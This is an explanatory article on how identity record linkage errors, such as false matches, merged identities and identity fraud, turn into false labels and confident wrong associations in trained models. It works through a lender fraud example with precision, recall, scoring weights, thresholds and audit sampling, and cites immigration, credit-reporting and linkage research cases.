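# How identity linkage errors in training data become confident false associations in AI systems

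## What an identity linkage error is and how it reaches a model

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records, in one dataset or several, concern the same person. The idea goes back to a 1946 article by Halbert Dunn in a public health journal, and many large files about people now depend on it. Hospitals, for example, use it to follow patients from one visit to the next, and lenders use it to check applicants against lists of known fraudsters. An identity linkage error is a wrong decision about whether records concern the same person. Developers train AI models on linked data, and a model trained on wrong links can learn a false association, meaning a connection between a person or group and a fact that is not true of them.

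A UK immigration case shows what can happen once such an error is in a file, although no trained model was involved. Duncan Lewis (2025), solicitors for a UK resident identified as "A", report that he had waited four years for a decision under the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens already living in the UK stay after Brexit. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had held up his application over criminal charges. He sent proof of a clean record and left for a short holiday. Staff took him off his flight home because there was a deportation order against him. Officials first told him that they had probably mixed up his file with that of a man of the same nationality, with a very similar name and birth date. He then received a letter saying that there was no mistake and that he was the deportee, living under another identity, and part of the evidence was a photograph of A in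 the deportee's file.

A spent nearly seven months shut out of the country before the Home Office conceded. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man* (2025), A's lawyers showed that he was studying at university and going to the gym at times when the deportee was in prison or immigration detention. The photograph had presumably entered the deportee's file through the mix-up itself, and officials then treated it as independent proof that the two were the same man.

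Police records can deepen an error in the same way. Iain Gould's *Man Subject to Multiple 'Mistaken Identity' Arrests Recovers £52,500 Damages* (2024), a lawyer's account, describes how Cambridgeshire Police confused a man called Xavier with one called Gabriel. After releasing Xavier without further action, the force added his birth date to Gabriel's profile on the Police National Computer. Any later check of Xavier's birth date against that profile would then find a match that it would not have found before the error. In 2019 the Home Office told Xavier that "ongoing criminal investigations" were blocking his application to stay.

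### Links, matches and identities

A link is a decision that two records, images or mentions concern the same person. *Data linkage in medical research* (Harron, 2022) defines two kinds of linkage error. A false match joins records of different people, while a missed match fails to join records of the same person. Missed matches are common where identifiers contain typing errors or change over time, as surnames can when people marry.

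If a linking program joins record 1 to record 2 and record 2 to record 3, it puts all three in one entry, so a single false match can combine two complete files. This creates a merged identity, an entry that contains the records of two or more people. Sharpe (2024), in *Immigration*, a written answer to Parliament, used much the same definition for a fault in the Home Office's Person Centric Data Platform, the database that holds identities from visa and settlement applications. Missed matches create a split identity, in which one person's records are spread across two or more entries. Someone who changes surname may have an entry under each name, with part of their credit history in each.

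A merged identity can harm everyone whose details it combines. Bancroft (2025), in *Canadian citizen's personal details shared with Russian woman*, reported that a Russian woman in London opened her electronic visa and found her details merged with a Canadian's, including the Canadian's passport details and telephone number. The Canadian lost her privacy. The Russian could not give her fingerprints for a visa application because officials believed she had already done so, and she later had trouble re-entering the country at Heathrow.

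Estimates of how common this is depend on what is counted. Sharpe answered that about 46,000 records had an identity issue, and that over 13,000 of these had already been resolved. A month later, Pursglove (2024), in *Immigration*, put the same problem at around 0.02% of customer records. Together, the two figures imply that the platform holds some 230 million records, so even this small rate affects tens of thousands of people. The Guardian, as quoted by Duncan Lewis, reported more than 76,000 people, but that count includes anyone listed with a wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

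### Training, labels and calibration

A predictive model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. To train it, developers supply past examples, each consisting of some inputs (such as an applicant's income or length of time at an address) and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs fit the labels about as closely as possible. Given a new applicant, the trained model produces a predicted probability, such as a 7% chance of fraud. A language model trains on text in a similar way, with the next word as the label, so nobody has to assign labels by hand, and nobody checks them.

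A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted outcomes are true. Among all the applicants to whom a lender's model gave a 7% chance of fraud, for example, about 7 in every 100 should be fraudsters. Checking this requires a record of who the fraudsters were, and linkage errors can corrupt that record. If a false match labels an honest person a fraudster, a model that predicts the mistake is scored as correct. Wrong target values like this are called label contamination, which can come from a wrong link or from a false identity. A model can therefore be confident and well calibrated against the record, yet repeatedly wrong about the same people.

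Much of the evidence on the effects of linkage errors comes from statistics and concerns human analysts. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) explains that false matches can dilute a real association between two variables or create a spurious one. Training also estimates associations from data, so false matches should affect trained models in the same way, but this is an inference from the statistics that the article did not test.

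### The lender example

The calculations use an invented example. A lender wants a model that predicts fraud. It has files on 100,000 past applicants and access to a register of known fraudsters. It has not investigated each applicant, so it labels them by linking their files to the register. If the linking program, or linker, decides that an applicant and a register entry are the same person, the applicant is labelled "fraud". Everyone else is labelled "not fraud". The register actually contains 1,000 of the applicants. The linker finds 900 of them and wrongly links 600 other applicants to register entries.

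| | Truly on the register | Not on the register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linker makes a link (label "fraud") | 900 correct links | 600 false matches | 1,500 |
| Linker makes no link (label "not fraud") | 100 missed matches | 98,400 correct non-links | 98,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of links that are correct, is 900 / 1,500, or 60%. Recall, the share of true matches that the linker found, is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Specificity, the share of true non-matches that the linker left unlinked, is 98,400 / 99,000, or 99.4%.

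So the linker correctly leaves 99.4% of innocent applicants unlinked, but 40% of the lender's fraud labels are wrong. Innocent applicants outnumber those on the register by 99 to 1, so an error rate of 0.6% among them produces about 600 false matches, or two for every three correct links. Harron notes that non-matches usually far outnumber matches, which makes precision and recall more informative than specificity. Specificity looks even better when calculated over pairs of records, as linkage studies often do. With 100,000 applicants, even a register of 1,000 entries makes 100 million possible pairs, and 600 false matches among those leave specificity above 99.999%.

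Whether to prioritize precision or recall depends on the purpose. Harron contrasts a system that guides drug treatment, where a false match could send medicine to the wrong patient, with one that invites people to screening, where a few mistaken invitations may be acceptable in order to reach everybody. A lender that rejects applicants based on its labels is closer to the drug system.

The errors in the example are also unevenly distributed. Of the 600 false matches, 300 involve a group of 5,000 applicants with common surnames. Fifty people in this group, or 1%, are truly on the fraud register, the same rate as among the other 95,000 applicants. The linker finds 45 of the 50, so recall is 90% here as well. But only 45 of the group's 345 fraud labels are correct, a precision of 13%, compared with 855 of 1,155, or 74%, among everyone else. An innocent applicant with a common surname has about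 a 6% chance of a false fraud label, against 0.3% for other innocent applicants.

Uneven linkage error, which the literature calls differential error, is linkage error whose rate differs between groups or depends on the outcome under study. A lender that compared only recall between the two groups would find no difference, but a model trained on the labels could learn to treat a common surname as a sign of fraud.

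### How a wrong identity gets into the training data

The lender's 600 false matches came from wrong links between records. Evidence against such an error usually exists somewhere, perhaps in a middle name or an old address that nobody compared. In A's case, the evidence was his movements on days when the other man was in custody. Better identifiers, or a closer look at the ones already on file, can in principle expose the error.

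Fraud is harder to catch by those means. Suppose a thief takes out a loan using a victim's name, birth date and national insurance number, and then defaults. The loan record matches the victim's file on every identifier, so a linker that works as designed will join the two, even though the debt is the thief's. A fraudster can instead invent a person, whose records link correctly to one another but describe nobody real. Comparing the identifiers again will not reveal either fraud. Fraud can also make an ordinary false match harder to undo. The deportee in A's case had a history of using false identities, and Duncan Lewis report that this made it more difficult to prove that A was not another of them.

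A name alone can link text or images to the wrong person. Someone building a face dataset may search for images by name and label every result with that name, even if some show a namesake, a different person with the same or nearly the same name. A language model's training text may include a news report about a convicted man and a staff page about a teacher who shares his name, and the model may then associate the conviction with the teacher. Neither process uses a birth date or address. Often no program explicitly decides that two mentions refer to the same person, so there may be no list of links to inspect afterwards.

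### Errors in training and errors at look-up

A finished system can also confuse two people without having learned anything false, if it searches a database and retrieves the wrong record. The nearest real parallel to the lender example, the US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), involved this kind of error. TransUnion, one of the three large US credit reporting agencies, sold a service that compared only the first and last names of consumers with those on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer's credit check returned an alert that his name matched one on the list. Although the alert reported only a name match, a salesman told Ramirez that the dealership would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list".

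No model had learned anything about Ramirez. TransUnion eventually removed the alert from his file, which is normally enough to fix a look-up error because the next search reads the corrected file. The UK's electronic visas are an extreme case of look-up. As Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* explains, the system keeps no stable record of a person's status and assembles it from dozens of databases each time the person has to prove it. A wrong record in any of them can affect any request, but once it is corrected at the source, the next request uses the corrected version.

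Once the lender has fitted its model to 600 false labels, correcting the register links does not change the model until someone retrains or otherwise alters it. The false labels also affect people outside the wrong records, because the model applies what it learned to new applicants who resemble the people in those records.

The class in the Supreme Court case had 8,185 members, all with misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the seven months at issue. The Court held that the other 6,332 could not sue for damages over the alerts, because alerts that stayed in the company's files had caused them no concrete harm. That reasoning may be sound for a database that people consult one file at a time, but a training program uses every file it receives, including those that no business ever requested.

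Many current chatbots can answer from what they learned in training or from a web page they have just retrieved, and the same false statement about a person can come from either. Switching off the search and asking again is a reasonable first test. If the false statement persists, a bad retrieval cannot be the whole explanation, though the model may have made the statement up rather than learned it from a wrong record.

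### The oversight pipeline

The oversight pipeline is the series of checks between raw data and a system's release, some of them done by people who did not build the model. At the lender, it might begin with whoever vets the register as a source. Someone should then check an audit sample, a randomly drawn set of links, against evidence that the linker did not use. Other staff test the trained model, and a manager or committee decides on release.

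Information about the links tends to get lost between these people. Harron and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in medical and administrative research, where one team uses names and birth dates to make the links and another receives the linked data without those identifiers. This protects privacy, but the analysts can't judge the links themselves. Some linking bodies pass on part of the missing information. NHS Digital, which has linked most hospital records for England's health service, gives users a rank for each link that shows which identifiers agreed. If the lender's modellers get no such information, they see a column with 1,500 entries marked "fraud" and can't tell the 600 from the 900. Testers who hold back some applicants to try the model on can't tell either, because the same linker labelled those applicants.

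Complaints from the people concerned are another check, and they can lead to corrections in the raw data before a lender buys it. But complaints don't always succeed at the same rate. ProPublica analysed federal complaint data and found that by October 2025 TransUnion was resolving complaints in consumers' favour roughly half as often as before the summer. The figure covers all types of credit report complaints, and it does not show how many of the rejected complaints were justified.

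A system can also go live with no working route for corrections. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a notice from the UK's data protection regulator, concerns Helios, a border watch-list system that the Home Office switched on in October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, but only the owner of the source data could correct them in Helios, and there was no dedicated way to reach that owner. Staff were told to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong. In the first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. A year later the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system, which by March 2026 had logged more than 6,500 incidents and led to the removal of around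 5,000 incorrect records. The regulator did not say how many of these came from wrong links.

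## Linking the records and auditing the links

The lender's 600 false matches came from its linker, which cleans the identifiers, chooses which pairs of records to compare, scores those pairs, accepts the ones above a threshold and groups the linked records into people. Each stage can introduce mistakes, which an audit of the finished links has to find.

### Cleaning identifiers and choosing pairs

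Cleaning puts names, dates and addresses into a common form, so that "Mike O'Neil" in one file can match "ONEIL, MICHAEL" in another. *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2021) uses Texas court and prison records in which each person has a number tied to their fingerprints, so records can be matched to the same person even when the names and birth dates differ. The linking program replaced nicknames with full names, checked whether a clerk had swapped two parts of a name, and gave names that sound alike the same phonetic code. Cleaning can also destroy evidence. If a program shortens "James" and "Jonathan" to the initial J, later stages can't tell them apart.

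Large files contain too many pairs to compare, about 2 trillion in the case of the Texas files. Blocking reduces the number by comparing only pairs that already agree on something, such as birth date and the sound of the surname. Gross and Mueller-Smith compared pairs that met at least one of ten such conditions, which left 17.6 million pairs and kept 95.2% of the true matches. The linker treated every other pair as a non-match, so even perfect scoring could not recover the remaining 4.8%.

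Blocking can lose far more than that. Feigenbaum, Helgertz and Price (2023), in *Examining the Role of Training Data for Supervised Methods*, searched the 1910 US census for 1,000 men sampled from the 1900 census. They compared only records with the same race and birthplace, similar names, and birth years no more than three years apart. Family trees compiled by genealogists supplied 581 true matches, but 129 of these did not meet these conditions, usually because of a very different first name or a mismatch in birth year or birthplace. If a developer calculates recall only on the pairs the linker compared, these people do not count as missed.

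### Scoring a pair

The geneticist Howard Newcombe and his collaborators introduced the basic scoring method in 1959, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave it a formal theory in 1969. Haque and Mengersen (2020) write in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* that many linkage systems are still based on that theory.

Probabilistic record linkage uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, the pair receives a weight of log2(m/u). If it disagrees, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each additional point of weight doubles the odds that the pair is a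 match.

Suppose the lender compares an applicant with a register entry, and the surname, first name and birth year agree but the postcodes differ. The weights below use invented values of m and u, with one row for a surname shared by 1 person in 100 and another for a surname shared by 1 in 10,000.

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname, if common | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 |
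| Surname, if rare | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.21 |
| First name | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 |
| Birth year | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.57 |
| Postcode | Disagrees | 0.70 | 0.001 | −1.74 |

The total is 16.9 with the common surname and 23.5 with the rare one. Converting a total into a probability also requires the odds of a match before any fields are compared. If the register has 1,000 entries, all of them applicants, then 1,000 of the 100 million possible pairs are true matches. The starting odds are about 1 to 100,000, which is a weight of −16.6. Adding this weight to each total gives 0.3 for the common surname, or odds of 1.2 to 1, and 6.9 for the rare surname, or odds of about 122 to 1. So the pair with the common surname has a 55% chance of being a match, and the pair with the rare surname has a 99% chance, although the same fields agree in both.

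Some linkers give more weight to agreement on rarer names. ANU's *9.2.1 Frequency Dependent Weight Calculation*, a page from a linkage program's manual, sets the agreement weight at log2(1/frequency), which gives almost the same surname weights as the table. Haque and Mengersen caution that typing errors are more common in rare names, so a table of name frequencies can mislead.

A linker that ignores rarity might use one average u of 0.001 for every surname. It would then score both pairs at 92%. With a threshold of 90%, it would accept both, and nearly half of links like the first would be false.

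Adding the weights also assumes that when two records belong to different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Names often violate this assumption. In some communities, a few first names are very common among people with a few surnames. If two different people with the same common surname have an 8% chance of sharing a first name, rather than 1%, the true match probability for the first pair falls from 55% to 13%. The lender's links in its common-surname group also have a precision of 13%.

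Linkers often have no known matches to calculate m and u from, so they estimate them from the files. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) explains that the resulting scores usually rank pairs fairly well even if the assumptions are wrong, but that reading the scores as probabilities requires stronger assumptions. The distinction matters for ambiguous pairs. *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (Real World Data Science, 2023), which introduces a free linkage program, gives an example in which several fields agree, the gender differs and the program calculates a 94% match probability. Someone has to check pairs like that one before treating 94% as the share that are correct.

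### Setting the threshold

Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs into links, non-links and uncertain cases for a person to review. Many projects use a single threshold instead. Lowering it finds more true matches but also admits more false ones, sometimes far more. *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases*, a study of stillbirths and dengue in pregnancy in Brazil, tried two thresholds on the same files. The stricter threshold produced 125 links, of which 102 were correct, and the looser one produced 788, of which 114 were correct. The extra 663 links contained 12 true matches. Precision fell from 81.6% to 14.5%, while recall rose only from 53.4% to 59.7%.

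The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false match does C times as much harm as a missed match, the lender should link a pair only when its match probability is above C/(C + 1). When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, so the lender should link the 55% pair with the common surname. When a false match is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%.

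Developers often choose a threshold that maximises the F-score, which combines precision and recall. Gross and Mueller-Smith got a threshold of 0.42 this way, so their linker accepted some pairs with a predicted match probability below one half. That may suit research on averages, but it is a poor default for labelling a named person as having committed fraud.

Fraud labels are rare, which gives the lender another reason to be strict. False matches make up 40% of the fraud labels, while the 100 missed fraudsters make up only 0.1% of the "not fraud" labels. Suppose a stricter threshold removed 500 of the false matches and 200 of the correct links. Precision would rise from 60% to 87.5%, and recall would fall from 90% to 70%. The "not fraud" class would then contain 300 fraudsters, still only 0.3% of its labels.

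Those 300 missed fraudsters may not be a random selection. Doidge and colleagues list age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status among the characteristics often associated with linkage error. If the stricter threshold mostly misses people who change their names or move often, the model will underestimate their risk of fraud. The lender can reduce this problem by leaving applicants with uncertain links out of training rather than labelling them "not fraud", although this leaves fewer examples of such people.

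False links between US historical records can distort estimates of economic mobility. Economists link fathers to their adult sons to estimate the intergenerational income elasticity, which measures how closely sons' incomes follow their fathers'. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a father with 10% more income tends to have a son with about 5% more. In *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (2020), Bailey, Cole and colleagues found that linking errors reduced this estimate by up to 29%, which would turn 0.5 into about 0.36. The working paper had put the reduction at up to 20%. The estimate falls because a false link pairs a father with someone else's son, whose income has little to do with his. This makes the country look more mobile than it was.

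Bailey and colleagues found that false links were systematically related to people's characteristics. An analyst therefore can't correct the estimate just by scaling it up, as they could if false links were random and shrank it in proportion to their share. The working paper advised researchers to put more effort into reducing false links and less into raising the number of matches. *Automated Linking of Historical Data* is more favourable to automation and reports that several methods have false positive rates below 5%. It also describes a trade-off between that rate and the share of true matches found, so a researcher who wants fewer false links has to accept a smaller sample.

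Some evidence suggests that matching can be too strict. Gross and Mueller-Smith simulated studies in which a link is itself the outcome, such as a link to an arrest record, which is close to the lender's situation. Missed matches and false matches both pushed the estimated effect of a treatment towards zero. They also cite work by Tahamont and colleagues in which probabilistic linkage did better than exact matching despite making more false matches. However, the outcome occurred in 25% to 75% of untreated people in the simulations, while fraud occurs among only 1% of the lender's applicants, so the same error rate would do much more damage to the lender's labels. The simulations also measured the accuracy of an average effect, where errors about different people can offset each other, but a false label can still do harm when an error about someone else offsets it in the average.

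### Grouping pairs into people

The linker then combines linked records into one entry, including records linked only through a third record. Gross and Mueller-Smith's linker did this even when its score for two records was too low to link them directly. This merging adds both true and false matches.

Incomplete records are the usual danger because they can match more than one person. Suppose record A is for James Khan, born on 3 May 1980 in Leeds, and record C is for Jamil Khan, born on 9 November 1980 in Leicester. These records differ too much for a sensible linker to join them directly. Record B belongs to James but contains only "J. Khan, 1980", so it conflicts with neither. If the linker joins B to both, only the link to C is wrong, but it merges the two men into a single entry. If each man already had an entry of ten records, that one link would falsely match 100 pairs of records.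 A similar link from Jamil to a third man would add all of the third man's records to the entry.

A linker can guard against this by comparing every pair inside a proposed group and splitting the group where birth dates or other stable facts conflict. Some methods score whole groups rather than separate pairs. Very large entries also deserve a check. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, found that OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, listed over 490 works and more than 120 institutions for an author called Long Chen. The entry evidently combined several researchers. Choi had good evidence for adding a second entry to it but didn't, because that would have enlarged the merged identity.

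### Rules, scores and trained matchers

The simplest linkers use exact rules. Gross and Mueller-Smith's rule matches two records if at least five of six details agree: first, middle and last name, and the day, month and year of birth. A probabilistic linker adds up weights, as in the lender's calculation. A trained matcher learns from pairs already labelled as matches or non-matches. Gross and Mueller-Smith preferred a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The figures below come from pairs not used to train the matchers, and fingerprints were used to determine which pairs were true matches.

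| Linker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 93% | 76% |
| Probabilistic score | 90% | 72% |
| Random forest, 5,000 pairs labelled by people | 95% | 77% |
| Random forest, 5,000 pairs labelled by fingerprint | 91% | 84% |
| Random forest, 1 million pairs labelled by fingerprint | 93% | 89% |

These files were harder to link than most, because the researchers first removed records with identical names and birth dates. The largest gain came from training on a million fingerprint-verified examples, which hardly any lender could obtain. Training also changed which people the errors affected. The exact rule found only 68% of the true matches among women, who change surname more often, while the best random forest found 88%. But the share of women's links that were false rose from 3% to 10%.

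Poor training labels do not always cause this much harm. Feigenbaum and colleagues deliberately added errors to the labelled pairs for their census linkage and found that the trained matchers still linked accurately. The matchers also performed about equally well with labels produced by each of three methods. The two studies used very different records, so the lender cannot use either to predict results on its own records. Doidge and colleagues conclude that the type of linker matters less than the quality of the identifiers and the people and computing power available. They also conclude that there are few large comparisons under varied conditions.

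### Language models as matchers

Language models can compare records without labelled examples. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) introduces EnsembleLink, which shortlists candidates for each record and then picks the most likely one. It matched names written in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish to their English versions better than an earlier tool that sends each pair to a commercial language model. This could help with the names that ordinary spelling comparisons handle worst. But some candidate will always rank first, even for the 99% of the lender's applicants who are not on the register, so the lender would still need a threshold for accepting a match.

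A name alone may not contain enough information for any model to tell whether two records refer to the same person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a test built from historical sources on the Mongol world, where one person can appear under very different names and two people can share one. Five models classified pairs of names as the same person, different people or ambiguous. On 316 pairs with names alone, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered "ambiguous" between 64% and 96% of the time. When they gave one of the other two answers, they were right at least 96% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, never answered "ambiguous" and was right 67% of the time.

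For 108 of the pairs, the researchers could add evidence from the sources, such as dates, relatives and offices held. Accuracy on these pairs rose to between 99% and 100% for the four larger models, and from 75% to 88% for Qwen3-8B. Five of the pairs were different people with exactly the same name. Given only the names, the five models got none of these 25 answers right, counting "ambiguous" as incorrect. With the evidence, they got 24 right and answered "ambiguous" once.

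Qwen3-8B's remaining errors are the more worrying result for anyone building labels. All 13 were false merges, out of 54 pairs of different people. The model had classified ten of those 13 correctly when given the evidence without the names, so adding a similar name was enough to reverse a correct answer. Some of the wrong answers came with high stated confidence.

The larger models' near-perfect scores do not carry over directly to the lender. Half of the 108 test pairs were true matches, and all had good evidence on both sides. Suppose blocking left the lender with 50,000 pairs, including all 1,000 true matches. A model that wrongly merged only 1% of the other 49,000 would create 490 false matches.

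Two models can agree on a false link, so their agreement can't replace evidence about the people. Choi gave Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 372 pairs of author names that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors. The models gave the same verdict on 157 pairs, or 42%, and in 96 of these both were unsure. They agreed with high confidence on "same person" for only seven pairs, and Choi's manual check confirmed six of them. The seventh joined Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two people with different Korean given names who had coauthors in common. Both models had relied on the same misleading clue. Seven pairs are too few to give an error rate.

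### Drawing an audit sample

An audit estimates how many of the finished links are correct. The auditor first decides which groups matter, such as people with common surnames, women or recent immigrants, and then samples links at random from each. Choosing links that look suspicious may find more errors, but it can't give the error rate. The auditor then judges each sampled link correct, false or undecidable. Undecidable links should stay in the count, since leaving them out can make the links look more accurate than they are.

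In the lender example, the auditor draws 100 of the 345 links in the common-surname group and finds 13 correct. Another sample might have given a slightly different number, so the result needs an interval. One standard method, Wilson's, takes the share correct p and the sample size n and calculates

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 13 out of 100 this gives about 8% to 21%. A second sample of 100 links from everyone else gives 74 correct, with an interval of about 65% to 82%. The intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

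If the auditor had instead drawn a single sample of 100 from all 1,500 links, about 23 would have come from the common-surname group, with 3 correct, and 77 from everyone else, with 57 correct. The auditor would have reported a precision of 60%, with an interval of about 50% to 69%. That is right for the links as a whole but far too high for people with common surnames and too low for everyone else. Splitting the sample by group afterwards would help a little, but 3 correct out of 23 gives an interval of about 5% to 32%. A group that supplied only 1% of the links might have one link in the sample, or none.

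When combining results from samples taken by group, the auditor must weight each result by that group's share of the links. The lender's overall precision is therefore 0.23 × 13% + 0.77 × 74% = 60%. Pooling the two samples gives 87 correct links out of 200, or 43.5%, which understates the precision because the audit deliberately oversampled the smaller group. Later calculations that bound the model's error need the group figures as well as the overall precision.

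If an audit of 100 links finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 4% by the same formula. A larger sample narrows the interval, and the lender could check every link in a group of 345.

Missed matches are harder to find by sampling. Only 100 of the lender's 98,500 unlinked applicants are on the register, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. Sampling heavily from pairs just below the threshold is more efficient, as is testing the linker on people already known to be on the register. Where few people are unlinked, an auditor can check them all. *Longitudinal child data*, a Canadian study that linked a group of children to their later tax records, reviewed all 91 people without a link and found that 14 should have had one. The study calls this a false negative rate of 15%, but that is the share of unlinked people who should have been linked. The share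 of true matches that the linker missed must be calculated over all true matches, including those it found. The study also drew 500 links at random across score ranges for independent review.

### Evidence the linker did not use

A reviewer who sees only the names and birth dates that the linker used will tend to make the same mistakes. Better evidence comes from information the linker did not use. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of links between mothers' and babies' hospital records in England. The linker had used details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. The test compared its links with maternity records from 15 hospital units, where each record held the NHS numbers of mother and baby together. Of 72,520 links, 99.1% were correct, and the linker had found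 98.7% of the true matches.

Feigenbaum and colleagues measured how much extra evidence helps human reviewers. Some reviewers saw only basic details such as name, age and birthplace, while others also saw the household and other census information. For the links that family trees could confirm or refute, the first group was right 92% of the time and the second 98%. If all the links the trees did not cover were wrong, the figures would be 78% and 90%.

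Agreement between reviewers was a poor guide to accuracy. When two reviewers with only the basic details both found a match for the same man, they chose the same record 99% of the time. Yet about 8% of the agreed links that could be checked against the family trees were wrong. The reviewers had the same limited information, so they often made the same mistake.

The fingerprint records show reviewers' errors more directly. Gross and Mueller-Smith gave 5,000 pairs to research assistants, with three people judging each pair and the majority deciding. The assistants saw names, birth dates, race and some details of the criminal case, and were told to declare a match only when confident. They found 92% of the true matches. They declared only 161 matches, of which 4%, or about six, were wrong. Judged against the fingerprints, the assistants gave too much weight to similar names and too little to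 birth dates, which led them both to miss true matches and to declare false ones.

Training a matcher on those judgements lowered recall more for some groups than for others. A random forest trained on the assistants' labels found 74% of the true links among Hispanic people, while one trained on fingerprint labels for the same number of pairs found 88%. Among white people, the figures were 81% and 89%. Part of the lower recall reflects a trade-off, because the matcher trained on the assistants' labels also made fewer false links overall. Still, a lender that used such reviewers to check its links could conclude that many correct links to Hispanic people were false.

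Fingerprints are not perfect either. The researchers cite error rates of around 0.1% for the best automated systems, and clerks can enter the wrong number. The lender will have no evidence as reliable as fingerprints, but it may have signatures, phone numbers, court documents or the applicant's address at the time of the fraud. The auditor also has to check where each item came from. In A's immigration case, the photograph that seemed to confirm the match was probably added to the file because of the match. And if a thief used a victim's real details, even a careful review of those details may confirm the false link.

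### Checks that need no reviewer

Some links join records that cannot belong to the same person. A hospital file may show an admission after the patient's death, or a lender's file may show an application made in person while the fraudster listed in the register was in prison. An auditor can search for such conflicts automatically, using dates that the linker ignored. The number found is only a minimum for the number of false links, because most false links join people whose records do not conflict.

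Counting can also reveal impossible links. Suppose again that the lender's register has 1,000 entries, each for a different person, and that no one applied twice. If the linker made 1,500 links, at least 500 must be false, and the lender can work this out without looking at any names. Doidge and colleagues recommend keeping a record of detected errors rather than just deleting them, because the people they affect may resemble those affected by undetected errors. Once the lender has a training dataset, software that looks for suspicious labels can flag more possible errors.

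Another check is to run the linker on records of people known to have no true match, so that every link it makes is false. Gross and Mueller-Smith used records of 330,756 people who were in prison in nine states on the same day, and who were therefore all different people. Their linker made 2,001 matches among them. The lender could run the same check on applicants whom investigators have cleared. At the error rates in the example, 1,000 cleared applicants with common surnames would produce about 61 false links, and 1,000 with other surnames would produce about 3. That comparison would expose the uneven linkage error before anyone trained a model.

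An auditor can compare linked and unlinked people to see who is missing. In the mother-baby records, Harron and colleagues found that 30% of the babies with missed matches had a medical condition at birth, compared with 9% of those with correct links. Babies from ethnic minorities were also more likely to have a wrong or missing link. The overall error rates of about 1% did not show these differences.

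Comparing linked and unlinked records works only when everyone in at least one of the files should have a match. Most of the lender's applicants should not be on the fraud register, so differences between linked and unlinked applicants are weak evidence of missed matches. If the lender knows that everyone on the register applied for a loan, it can compare linked and unlinked register entries instead. Every entry without a link is then a missed match, and the ages, surnames and addresses in those entries show which kinds of fraudsters the model would learn to treat as honest.

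## Identity fraud: records that link correctly to a false identity

Fraud can pass a linkage audit because the fraudster chose identifiers that would match. Suppose a thief borrows money in Maria's name and never repays it, and the register of known fraudsters then lists her details. When Maria applies to the lender, the linker joins her application to that entry, and an auditor counts the link as correct.

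Suppose 60 of the lender's 900 correct links are of this kind. The audited precision would still be 60%, but only 840 of the 1,500 "fraud" labels, or 56%, would belong to people who committed fraud. A better linker would give these 60 matches higher scores without correcting their labels.

### Identity theft

Identity theft adds a record of the thief's actions to the victim's file. That record can enter a model as a label or as an input. If the lender is training a model to predict fraud, Maria's own income, job and years at her address are labeled "fraud", and the model learns to associate applicants like her with fraud. If the lender is predicting repayment instead, the thief's default is an input, and it lowers Maria's score. Because victims like her usually go on to repay, the model also learns to give past defaults slightly too little weight.

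The thief's own file shows no default, so one theft can produce two wrong labels, with the victim marked as a fraudster and the thief as honest.

Medical files can contain the same kind of error. In *Medical Identity Theft*, Fromer (2007) gives hypothetical examples of a patient whose file contains the wrong blood type, a gallbladder operation that never happened or somebody else's scan. Suppose a thief receives diabetes treatment on a victim's insurance, and a hospital includes the victim's file in the training data for a model that predicts diabetes. The file combines the thief's diagnosis with years of the victim's normal blood tests, so the model learns that such results can precede diabetes. If the hospital uses the diagnosis as an input to predict kidney disease, the victim's predicted risk will be too high.

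### Synthetic identities

A synthetic identity is an invented person, often built from a mix of real and made-up details. A fraudster might combine a child's national insurance number with a false name and birth date, then take out small loans and repay them. Once the invented person has a good credit history, the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

Until that moment, the lender's data show a customer who always repays, and a model trained on them learns to rate applicants with similar details as safe. The label may stay wrong afterwards because, with no victim to complain, the lender may write off the loan as an ordinary bad debt and never add the invented customer to the fraud register.

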